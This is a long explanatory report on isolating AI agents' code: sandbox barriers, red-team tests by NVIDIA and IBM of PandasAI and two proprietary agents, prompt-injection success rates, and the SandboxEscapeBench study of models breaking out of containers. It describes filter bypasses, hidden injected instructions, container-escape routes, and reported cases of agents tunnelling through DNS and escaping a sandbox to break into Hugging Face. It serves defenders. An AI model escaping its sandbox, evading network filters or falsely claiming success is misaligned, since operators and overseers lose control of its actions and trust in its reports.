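# Common isolation failures in AI agent sandboxes: prompts as barriers, trusted containers, persistent workspaces and oversized hypervisors

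## Where model-written code runs and what isolates it

A code interpreter is a tool that runs code a language model has written and returns the output to the model. Chat assistants use one to total a spreadsheet or draw a chart. AI agents, programs in which a model takes many steps towards a goal with little human approval, use one to install packages, run tests and edit files. In both cases the code runs on a real machine, and a sandbox is the environment meant to limit what the code can read, change and reach there. The host is the machine and operating system underneath the sandbox. An escape happens when code inside the sandbox gains access to the host that the sandbox should have denied.

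*A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (Luis Cardoso, 2026) counts at least four different boundaries that people call a sandbox. "Container" is also ambiguous. To most engineers, it means a group of processes that have a restricted view of the system but still use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. But OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation uses the word for a fully sandboxed virtual machine, which provides much stronger isolation.

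### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks which region grew fastest.

1. The application sends the question and the file to the company that runs the model. OpenAI copies every file in the model's input into the sandbox automatically.
2. The model produces either a direct answer or a short program.
3. The company runs the program inside the sandbox, on its own servers.
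4. The output goes back to the model. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* returns the program's ordinary output, any error messages and a return code, which is zero for success.
5. The model writes its answer from that output, or changes the program and tries again. OpenAI lists this retrying among the tool's main uses.

Hostile instructions can come from the user or from the spreadsheet. A cell can hold a sentence addressed to the model, and once the program prints that cell, the sentence enters the model's context alongside the user's question. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes the general point that whatever one tool returns can influence which tool the model uses next. An agent with wider access also reads web pages, bug reports, log lines and descriptions of third-party tools, and strangers write much of that text. If the sandbox can download packages,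 they can bring in hostile code directly, without misleading the model.

The program can read the uploaded file and anything else in the sandbox, including whatever an earlier task left there. With a network connection, it can send that material to an outside address or probe machines on the company's internal network. If someone has put a password or an access token in the sandbox, the program can use or copy it. It can also run up costs, and Cardoso mentions cryptocurrency mining and runaway builds. The program can do all of this without escaping the sandbox, as long as the sandbox permits it.

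### Why the code is untrusted when the user is honest

Prompt injection is the best-known reason to isolate model-written code. Text that the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and it then writes the attacker's code on behalf of a user who asked for something else.

A model can do harm by mistake, without an attacker setting it off. It may delete the wrong folder, or try to install a package whose name it made up and someone has since used to publish malware. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, lists these invented package names among the risks of running an agent unprotected.

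A model may also pursue its assigned task in ways its operators have forbidden. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. The network filter did not cover DNS. No attacker had steered the agent, and its code was unlikely to be a mistake, since it reached the chatbot. Prasakis points to another OpenAI case, in which an agent system exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to leave its sandbox, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

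These causes call for different remedies in the model and its inputs. A detector for injected text won't catch a package name the model invented, and a more capable model may make fewer mistakes but be better at finding gaps in a filter. The sandbox has to contain the code whatever the cause. Prasakis therefore calls the reason for an agent's hostility immaterial and assumes an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker whose injection succeeds controls everything the agent does. Podala Narasimha's paper reports no measured attack rates, so it supports a design approach but doesn't estimate how often the worst case occurs.

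shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) distinguishes servers that run strangers' code, where the threat is a real attacker, from a developer's laptop, where the agent is mostly helpful but sometimes careless or confused. It argues that guardrails in the operating system are enough on the laptop. The OpenAI cases make that harder to defend, because an agent that finds an uncovered path through a filter has done what an intruder would do. However, both cases arose in OpenAI's own training and testing, which is quite different from an assistant fixing a bug on a laptop.

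### Six barriers and one system call

A program opens a file by making a system call, a request that the kernel carries out with full privileges. According to shayon.dev, Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of C code behind them. A bug in any part of that code that a hostile program can reach may give that program control of the machine. If model-written code tries to open a file of saved passwords on the host, the outcome depends on the barrier that isolates it.

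The weakest barriers are instructions to the model, such as never to touch credentials, and filters that scan its code for suspicious commands before it runs. Neither has any effect once the code is running. Its system calls go straight to the host kernel, which opens a file for any program whose user account has permission. These barriers hold only if the model obeys its instructions whatever it reads, or if the filter recognises every harmful program, however disguised. Podala Narasimha accepts that such measures make misbehaviour less likely but classes them as hygiene, because an attacker can search for inputs that defeat them.

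Operating-system restrictions make the kernel block forbidden actions. On Linux, seccomp limits which system calls a process may make, and Landlock limits which files it may touch. Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. The call to open the password file still reaches the host kernel, but the kernel checks it against a policy and returns an error, regardless of what persuaded the model to write the code. This protection depends on both the policy and the kernel that enforces it being correct. The developers of gVisor, who have a stake because they offer an alternative, argue that a policy offers little protection unless it closely fits the program. They add that some programs depend on calls so broad that a safe filter may be impossible to write.

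Containers combine several such kernel features. Namespaces give the processes inside their own file tree, process list and network interfaces. Control groups cap memory and processor time, and seccomp blocks some system calls. The request for the password file again goes to the host kernel, which looks the name up in the container's file tree and normally finds nothing, because the host's file lies outside that tree. shayon.dev calls namespaces "visibility walls". They hide the file but put nothing between the code and the kernel. Docker, a widely used container system, blocks 40 to 50 system calls by default and leaves about 300 available.

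The host kernel therefore has to be free of exploitable faults in everything those 300 calls touch, and so does the container runtime, the program that starts containers. Shayon.dev describes a flaw in runc, the standard runtime, that was disclosed in January 2024. Runc left a reference to the host's files open when it handed control to the container, and code inside could use that reference to escape even though the container's own view of the files was intact. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025. The SandboxEscapeBench experiment has measured how often language models manage to escape containers themselves. Careless configuration can also let code escape, even when the software has no flaw. Docker's privileged mode, which developers sometimes switch on to get a single extra permission, also removes most of the other restrictions.

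Containers are still useful. According to shayon.dev, Docker with a seccomp profile is probably fine for code that the operator wrote and reviewed, and Cardoso says much the same about code in the same circle of trust as the host. Hardening a container is also worthwhile, but any system calls the operator leaves available still execute in the shared kernel.

A user-space kernel handles the code's system calls in place of the host kernel. In gVisor, which Google uses internally, a program called the Sentry sits between the code and the host. According to shayon.dev, the Sentry reimplements around 200 Linux system calls in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors, and makes only about 70 kinds of system call to the host. When the code tries to open the password file, the Sentry receives the request and searches the sandbox's own file tree.

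If a requested file is in that tree but stored on the host, the Sentry relies on a helper process called the Gofer. In the older design, which Google Cloud has described, the Sentry forwarded each request to the Gofer, which vetted it and opened the file. These round trips were slow. In *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*, Ranjan (2023) announced a new default in which the Gofer gives the Sentry references to the storage that the operator has assigned to the sandbox, and the Sentry opens files there directly. Accounts such as shayon.dev's, in which the Sentry never opens a host file, fit the older design, which operators can still select.

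To break out of gVisor, an attacker has to find a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host kernel that is reachable through the few system calls the Sentry may make. The gVisor developers stress that the two share no code, so one bug is unlikely to affect both. The Sentry has had vulnerabilities. The extra layer also slows programs that read and write a lot, and some Linux software does not run correctly on it.

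A virtual machine gives the code its own kernel, called the guest kernel. On Linux hosts, KVM, a part of the host kernel, uses processor features to run the guest in separate memory. The virtual machine monitor, or VMM, is an ordinary host program that sets up the machine and imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. A microVM is a virtual machine built to start quickly, with very few imitated devices.

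Inside a microVM, the request for the password file goes to the guest kernel, which searches a virtual disk that doesn't contain the host's files and so doesn't find it. If a requested file is on the virtual disk, the guest kernel may need to fetch its data from there, and the VMM then reads the bytes from a disk image on the host. gVisor's *Security Model* describes this indirect route. The host kernel handles a read of the image and never receives the file name that the code supplied. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine and would need a flaw in the VMM's device code, KVM or the processor to get out. Firecracker, the VMM that Amazon built to run microVMs, had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, according to The Morning Paper's *Firecracker* (2020).

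gVisor's developers warn against treating the hardware boundary as a guarantee. Some device emulation runs in the host kernel, where it can be more complex than a simple system call, and many operators run the VMM without a sandbox of its own, so that a successful attack on it may open the whole host. The warning comes from a competitor again, but it names the right places to look. It also applies with more force to a full virtual machine, in which the same KVM works with a VMM that imitates far more hardware. QEMU, the usual example, supports USB, video and audio devices. The call to open a file takes the same route as in a microVM, but every additional device that the guest can reach is more code that has to be free of faults.

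A full virtual machine is therefore heavier than a microVM without being a stronger barrier. Its advantage is extra features. Firecracker deliberately omits direct access to graphics processors, which some AI workloads need, and the ability to add processors to a running machine. None of these barriers closes side channels, in which code infers secrets from the behaviour of shared processor hardware. Protection against those depends on the host kernel and the hardware makers.

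### Lifetime, network and credentials

Cardoso recommends asking of any sandbox what the code shares with the host, what it can access, and what survives between runs. How strongly a sandbox isolates code and how long its contents last are separate decisions. OpenAI's hosted code interpreter discards its virtual machine, including any files, after 20 minutes without use. Anthropic's hosted containers have no internet access, but a customer can restore one for up to 30 days after its creation.

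The isolation technology does not determine whether a sandbox is short-lived or persistent either. When AWS announced Firecracker, it prioritized transient workloads over long-running ones, and LWN noted at the time that Firecracker intentionally had no way to save a running machine. Saving and restoring microVMs has since become a standard way to start them quickly. gVisor can also save and restore sandboxes. *Blink and it's back* (Chen, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes saving every process, open file and network connection in a sandbox together with its memory, and restoring a 2 GiB sandbox from disk in 939 milliseconds. Even with strong isolation, one task in a long-lived workspace can leave something behind for the next, and Podala Narasimha warns of contamination between sessions when a sandbox persists across users.

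Network access is a separate decision from host isolation. A microVM with an open internet connection keeps hostile code away from the host but does not stop that code from sending the user's files to a stranger's server. Prasakis therefore draws one boundary between the sandbox and the host, to protect the user's computer, and another between the sandbox and every other machine, to protect the data inside the sandbox and to protect outsiders from the agent.

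Credentials need separate treatment because a task may require a password or token that the code should never hold. InfoQ (2025) describes how Anthropic handles this in the web version of Claude Code, its coding agent. Inside the sandbox, git, the program that uploads code changes, has only a limited credential that works with Anthropic's proxy, a server outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each request, for instance that it changes only the permitted branch, then attaches the real token and passes the request to GitHub. Hostile code in the sandbox could still misuse the permitted branch, but it could not steal the token and use it elsewhere.

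### Four recurring mistakes

An anti-pattern is a common design choice that looks reasonable but regularly causes the same failure. Four of them recur in agent sandboxes:

- Prompts as barriers: the operator relies on instructions to the model, or on a filter that inspects its code, to keep harmful code from doing damage.
- Trusted containers: the operator runs potentially hostile code in an ordinary container and counts on the shared host kernel to contain it.
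- Persistent workspaces: the operator keeps files, packages, settings or running processes from one task to the next, so that a later task inherits whatever an earlier one left behind.
- Oversized hypervisors: the operator runs a virtual machine on software that imitates more hardware than the job needs, and so gives hostile code more to attack.

A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines. On Linux, it consists of KVM and a virtual machine monitor (VMM), such as QEMU or Firecracker. "Oversized hypervisor" usually means an oversized VMM. An operator who replaces QEMU with Firecracker keeps KVM and changes only the VMM. This distinction is easy to miss because QEMU and KVM are so often used together. *Firecracker*, the 2020 paper on Amazon's system, reports that most comparable earlier projects were based on that combination.

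## Prompts and filters as the only barrier: findings from three security tests

Security teams at NVIDIA and IBM have tested three systems that ran model-written code with little containment beyond instructions to the model, filters on its code or a person's approval. In all three, the testers ran their own commands on the infrastructure behind the product. They didn't need a flaw in the host's kernel, because the code already had the access they wanted.

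### NVIDIA's analytics workflow

*How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a review by NVIDIA's AI red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team reviewed an internal tool that answered questions about data. A user typed a question in ordinary language, and a guardrail prompt screened it by telling a model which topics to allow. Another step extracted the data and chart type the user wanted. A model then wrote Python to produce the answer, and the application ran that code without a sandbox.

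PandasAI, the open-source library that turned questions into code, had its own defences. It blocked certain imports, kept lists of what the code was allowed to use, and had measures meant to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules.

The red team got past all of it. The guardrail, the extraction step and the code-writing step each relied on a model that read the attacker's text, so the text could steer them. The code sanitiser was ordinary software, and it failed because it trusted some data-analysis libraries. Those libraries had imported others for their own use, and hostile code could reach dangerous functions through those imports. In one demonstration, the team replaced the language model with a stand-in that always returned hostile code, and the code ran even though the user had asked an innocent question about sales. Improving the model can't fix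 this fault, which is in the sanitiser itself.

CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), the official notice of the flaw, lists versions 2.4.3 and earlier as vulnerable. Anyone with access to the chat prompt could run Python with the privileges of the PandasAI process, then take over the machine or attack services connected to it. An outside researcher publicly reported the initial issue in April 2023, more than 21 months before the notice appeared.

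SinaptikAI, which maintains the library, responded by adding three security settings, one of which turns protection off. It also added an agent that uses a language model to check whether code is safe, and an optional sandbox that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA expects attackers to get past the safety agent because it still depends on recognising harmful code. The container keeps the code away from the application's own files and memory, whatever the code does. But developers have to add the sandbox themselves, and an application without it still depends on the checks.

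NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this advice, and its article recommends several NVIDIA products. But the central finding doesn't depend on those products, and the library's maintainers accepted it and changed their software.

### IBM's tests of two proprietary agents

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, looked at whether companies that sell agents take more care than the makers of a free library like PandasAI. Their team at IBM Research carried out two penetration tests, or authorised attacks, on proprietary agents in 2025. The paper doesn't name the products.

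One test targeted an assistant that finds and fixes bugs in projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone can describe a bug by opening an issue. When the project's owner put a special tag on the issue, the assistant copied the project, looked for the bug and proposed a fix. The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a running copy in an isolated cloud environment. They say the inside information only saved time, and that a determined attacker could have learned much the same by using the assistant.

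To restrict the assistant's commands, the developers drew up an allowlist from those it had used most in benchmark tests, leaving out any they considered dangerous. They also banned risky options, stopped it redirecting output to other files, and checked commands with parsers instead of just searching for suspicious words. But some permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs. The software also skipped the list of banned commands once it found a match on the allowlist, so an attacker could attach a banned command to a permitted one.

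Anyone who could open an issue could exploit this. The testers opened a connection from the assistant's container to their own server and found that the container could reach cloud storage holding copies of other projects that used the assistant. The company's monitoring didn't flag the activity, because it came from a trusted internal service.

The owner's approval didn't help either. The developers told the testers that anyone who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting can hide text on the displayed page, and the assistant read the raw version, so an owner could approve an issue without seeing the instructions hidden in it.

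The other product was a platform on which customers built their own chatbot agents. It offered a Python interpreter and a way to add custom tools, with few restrictions, because the developers expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. The testers, acting as an ordinary customer, asked for code that would open a connection to an outside machine. The model flagged that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The custom tools also had a debugging feature that ran code without involving the model, so no prompt or safety training could have stopped it.

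The container behind this platform did not limit outgoing traffic and filtered few system calls. It contained internal service addresses and certificates, and some data from earlier runs remained in its storage.

Eykholt and colleagues blame heavy reliance on user review and pattern matching. That explanation fits the GitHub assistant well, but the second platform had hardly any filter, and its main fault was running unrestricted code in a poorly isolated container. The researchers also identify a cause that applies more widely. The GitHub assistant's developers trusted cloud infrastructure that had safely hosted ordinary applications, whose functions are fixed in advance, whereas an agent writes new code in response to whatever it reads.

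Two products are too few to show how common these faults are. The GitHub assistant also ran on open models from 2025. A newer model might have ignored more of the hostile instructions, but the command filter would have the same loopholes with any model.

### What an instruction, a filter and a reviewer cannot do

An instruction changes how likely a model is to do something, but not whether the system allows it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of models in deliberately confusing simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of the relevant tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The policy is well worth having, since it prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions, but the payment system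 still accepted the rest.

A control outside the model takes away the agent's permission to perform an action. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. He has the Kubernetes server reject any deletion request from an agent's account, instead of relying on a prompt that tells the agent never to delete a running service. The server applies that rule even if the agent bypasses its usual tools and contacts it directly with a stolen token. He says the model is not a security boundary, meaning that the rule has to hold even when an attacker chooses every action the agent takes.

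The rule also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its tools could run in containers, but by default its main session ran unsandboxed, with the user's privileges. In theory, an injected instruction could make the agent edit its own configuration and turn off its protections.

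Code filters have a different weakness. A filter has to predict what a program will do, including through combinations of permitted functions, whereas the kernel only has to check each request as it arrives. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour will have a given property, such as never reading a password. A filter can stay safe by rejecting everything it can't prove harmless, but it would then reject a lot of ordinary data analysis.

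Filters work better when an agent can only choose from a few fixed operations, such as "total this column", because the application can then check each request reliably. Eykholt and colleagues recommend checks of this kind on requests to tools. These checks don't help much with a code interpreter, which is meant to run programs nobody wrote in advance. Even a short list of shell commands turned out to include several that could start other programs. Coding agents that run pre-approved commands without asking have the same problem.

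A human reviewer sees the text of a command, but its effect also depends on files, settings and programs that aren't on the screen. The reviewer may not see all the text either, as the GitHub test showed. Trail of Bits, a security company, says it got past human approval in three agent platforms and ran its own code on them. Approval works best for single actions whose consequences are visible, such as a payment with an amount and a recipient. The owner who tagged a GitHub issue instead approved an open-ended series of commands that didn't exist yet.

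### How often injection succeeds in 2026

Developers have become much better at training models to resist prompt injection. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, the UK and US government AI institutes and other model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were chosen because they worked against many models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of at least one success. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. These figures are for the model alone, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

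OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in its own automated tests, up from 96.23%. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% shouldn't be compared directly with Anthropic's 2.0%, because the two companies used different attack sets. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both system cards, scored 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's.

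Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, compares models from more developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection when the tracker launched, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts. The worst result was 94.3%, for an open Nvidia model. An operator who switches to a cheaper open model may therefore lose most of this protection even if the prompt stays the same.

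All these rates depend on who is attacking. In OpenAI's tests against the older GPT-5.1, its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Known attacks are also a poor guide to new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research in which a small model trained on 7,132 successful attacks was easier to hijack than one trained on 4,282. In the worst case for each, attackers succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on more attacks and 11 of 40 against the other. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly contained rewordings of the same few tricks.

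After the same researchers trained a model with their own method, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of a deliberately difficult set of tasks. In their results, PromptGuard, a detector that discards suspicious documents, blocked one attack slightly more often than the trained model did, but the agent using it completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time.

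The best evidence for layered defences comes from Anthropic's browser tests. Anthropic combined a detector on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and none of its attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented this as a possible solution. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code that scored 0.00%, after which a researcher succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

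Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reasonably argues that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

### What 1% means over 1,000 attempts

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attempts are independent, and nobody stops them. On average, 10 of 1,000 attempts will succeed. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance per attempt. For 1,000 attempts at 1%, this gives 99.996%. This chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

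The same formula can be applied to the rates that Anthropic measured for Opus 5:

| Success rate per attempt | Average successes in 1,000 | Chance of at least one | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (example) | 10 | 99.996% | 69 |
| 0.56% (adaptive attacks on coding tasks) | 5.6 | 99.6% | 124 |
| 0.2% (Gray Swan benchmark) | 2 | 86.5% | 347 |

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Some situations are harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing one of the hard ones.

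Anthropic's coding test shows the same pattern. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, compared with about 27 expected if every attempt had carried the same independent risk. With Anthropic's detector switched on, the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell to 4.

The average of 10 successes depends only on the 1% average success rate, not on whether the attempts are independent. If 1 target in 100 always falls to an attack and the other 99 never do, someone who attacks a single target 1,000 times has only a 1% chance of getting in, while someone who attacks 1,000 different targets once each will get into about 10. The second attacker is the more realistic worry with prompt injection, because one hostile web page can attack every agent that reads it.

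Anthropic argues that its tests favour the attacker, since real attackers don't know the target's set-up and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair point for many products, but it didn't hold for IBM's GitHub assistant, which explained in public comments how it had handled failed attempts. An attacker could practise on their own project until an attack worked, then use it on someone else's. The rates are also measured per attempted attack, and most ordinary tasks contain no attack, so a 1% rate doesn't mean that one task in 100 goes wrong.

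### What prompts are good for behind an enforced boundary

Expected damage is roughly the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the damage each success can do. Training, prompts and filters reduce the share that succeed, and a sandbox limits the damage from each success. The two are worth combining, and neither NVIDIA nor Eykholt and colleagues suggest giving up filters. Even with an enforced boundary, a filter that stops 99 attacks in 100 saves the operator 99 clean-ups, and its alerts can reveal attempted attacks.

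Prompts can also express instructions that no kernel policy can. A sandbox can limit an agent to one folder, but it can't distinguish a sensible edit from a foolish one inside that folder. A prompt can include instructions to change as little as possible, or to check before deleting work that the user might want.

Some attacks never cross the sandbox boundary. IBM's testers found that when an error report contradicted the code, the GitHub assistant often treated the report as correct. A stranger could therefore influence the assistant's proposed repair by reporting an invented bug. A perfect sandbox wouldn't have stopped this, because proposing repairs was the assistant's job. The remaining defences are a model that is harder to fool and a developer who reads the proposed change itself before accepting it.

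## Containers trusted to hold hostile code: the SandboxEscapeBench experiment

IBM's testers never had to break out of a container, so their results don't show whether one would have held.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measures how well language models can break out of containers. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, put models inside deliberately weakened containers and told them to escape. They note that large providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, but much open-source agent software still relies on standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

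### A container inside a virtual machine

The researchers ran a container inside a virtual machine, which served as the host, and placed a text file in the virtual machine's own file system, where the container shouldn't be able to reach it. A model that read the file had escaped the container but was still inside the virtual machine, away from the computer running the experiment.

A model scored only if it submitted the exact text of the file, so a false claim of success did not count. This mattered because some models often made such claims. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per run.

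SandboxEscapeBench has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness. Four involve orchestration (Kubernetes), eight the container runtime and its settings, and six the kernel. A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional familiar with container escapes would need. Level 1 means under ten minutes, and level 5 means one to two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two levels.

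The models could run any command inside the container, with administrator rights in most tasks. They could reach the host and the internet over the network but had no search tool. Their instructions included the goal of escaping but not the container's weakness. Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

### The first results

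GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs (95% confidence interval: 40% to 60%), and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% (39% to 59%). GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-5, escaped in only 27% (19% to 37%). At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs (26% to 56%).

Marchand and colleagues report no successes at levels 4 and 5, but their full results show Opus 4.5 solving one level 5 task in two of five attempts. The 49% total is correct only if it includes those two runs. Opus 4.5 took an easier route through the task than the researchers intended, which may be why the text omits them.

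The paper also says that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of samples, meaning runs, but this is probably a slip. The model escaped in 44 of 90 runs, which is 49%, or 52% excluding six runs missing from the full results, apparently because of errors. The 56% figure matches the share of tasks it solved at least once, 10 of 18. The paper compares it with a newer model's 100%, which is also a share of tasks solved at least once.

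GPT-5.2's low score may partly reflect refusals. About 46% of its runs contained some form of refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation, and in 92% of its failed runs it gave up before using all its tokens. The researchers attribute a large share of its failures to refusals, but they also suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent.

### Newer models with 40 times the tokens

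Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Marchand and colleagues tested it and several other new models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts and escaped in 84% of its runs (76% to 91%). In all 14 failed runs, it crashed its own sandbox, which the researchers count as a failure because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent.

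Eight of the tasks contain only a configuration mistake, while the other ten involve a published software flaw. The full results, sorted this way, show where the newer models improved:

| Model | Tokens per run | Escapes through configuration mistakes | Escapes through software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 24 of 40 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 |
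| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 36 of 40 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 40 of 40 | 19 of 50 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 |

The best models in the first round already exploited almost every configuration mistake. Nearly all the improvement since then has been in exploiting software flaws.

Some of that improvement comes from the larger budget. In the first round, success rose steadily as models used more tokens, so comparing Opus 4.5 at 2.5 million tokens with Mythos Preview at 100 million overstates the difference between the models. The claim that Mythos Preview solved every task depends on a single success in five attempts at one level 4 task.

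GPT-5.5 did not match Mythos Preview on SandboxEscapeBench, escaping in 64% of runs with the same budget. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 does match Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

Reports from March 2026 describe only the first round. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that no model solved the hardest tasks. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that no model solved the kernel-level exploits. That claim was too strong even then, because GPT-5 had exploited Dirty Pipe, a Linux kernel flaw from 2022, in all five of its attempts.

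### Mistakes that configuration can fix

Excess privileges are the most common weakness in the benchmark. Linux divides the administrator's powers into about 40 permissions, called capabilities, and Docker withholds most of them by default. Some apply to the whole machine, even though the container sees only part of it. For example, a container that is allowed to load kernel modules can add its own code to the host's kernel. Another capability lets code read files without the usual permission checks, which can expose host files outside the container's file tree. In these cases the kernel is working correctly, because the operator has allowed these actions.

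Access to the container daemon, the background service that starts containers, is just as serious because the daemon normally has full rights on the host. A developer may give an agent this access so that it can build and test containers. Hostile code can then use the daemon to start another container with none of the first one's restrictions. In Kubernetes, an account that is allowed to create any kind of workload gives code much the same power.

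Writable host folders are often necessary, because a coding agent has to edit the user's project. But if the shared folder contains the host's own configuration, code in the container can change instructions that the host later carries out with its own privileges.

An operator can remove all three weaknesses by changing settings. Docker, as quoted by iVision, advises running a container's program as an ordinary user. If the program has to run as administrator, a user namespace can map that administrator to an unprivileged account on the host. Xebia recommends removing all capabilities, making the container's file system read-only, and limiting its memory and processes. The operator should also block the container's access to the daemon and share only the folders the task needs.

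These changes take little work compared with moving to virtual machines, and they remove the weaknesses that GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 exploited almost every time. But some agents need what these settings remove. For example, an agent that builds containers needs some kind of daemon, so the operator has to give it a separate one on a machine the agent can safely take over.

### Flaws in the runtime and the shared kernel

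Two of the tasks use old flaws in runc. One is the January 2024 flaw that leaked a reference to the host's files. The other, from 2019, let a container overwrite the runc program on the host, so the host ran the attacker's code the next time it used runc. A runtime must act with the host's privileges while it sets up or enters a container, so a mistake at that point can give those privileges to the code inside. Strict settings may block a particular attack, but updating runc is the dependable fix.

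Kernel flaws are harder to deal with. The kernel keeps the records of which files, processes and permissions belong to each container. If hostile code can corrupt the kernel's memory, it can change or bypass those records, however strict the container's settings are. Updates fix only the flaws that someone has found and reported.

A flaw called Copy Fail demonstrated this outside the benchmark in April 2026. It had been in the Linux kernel since 2017 and affected most versions of Linux, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory (the page cache). Copy Fail let an ordinary user change the cached copy of any file they could read, even without permission to edit it.

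Each container on a machine has its own file tree, but all of them share the host's page cache, so a change to the cache from one container can affect programs outside it. *copy.fail* cites this sharing in explaining why the flaw matters for Kubernetes. *Copy Fail* (Im, May 2026) showed that an attacker could use the flaw to go from a container to full control of the Kubernetes host.

An operator who had installed every update and removed every unnecessary privilege could still have been vulnerable to the flaw for nearly nine years. The University of Toronto gave administrators good advice, which was to patch container hosts and other shared machines as soon as possible or apply a temporary mitigation, but they could follow it only after the flaw became public.

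Like Copy Fail, GhostLock is a 2026 kernel flaw that allows escape from a container, as Krčmář reports in *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota*. Exploits can also appear before updates do. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes six Linux flaws that became public in October, one of which had a working exploit for administrator access and no fix yet in the kernel.

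Every escape in AISI's first round used a weakness that was already public, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether models can discover new ones. But AI is already helping people find them. For example, the researcher who found Copy Fail used AI-assisted analysis.

### From benchmark scores to real deployments

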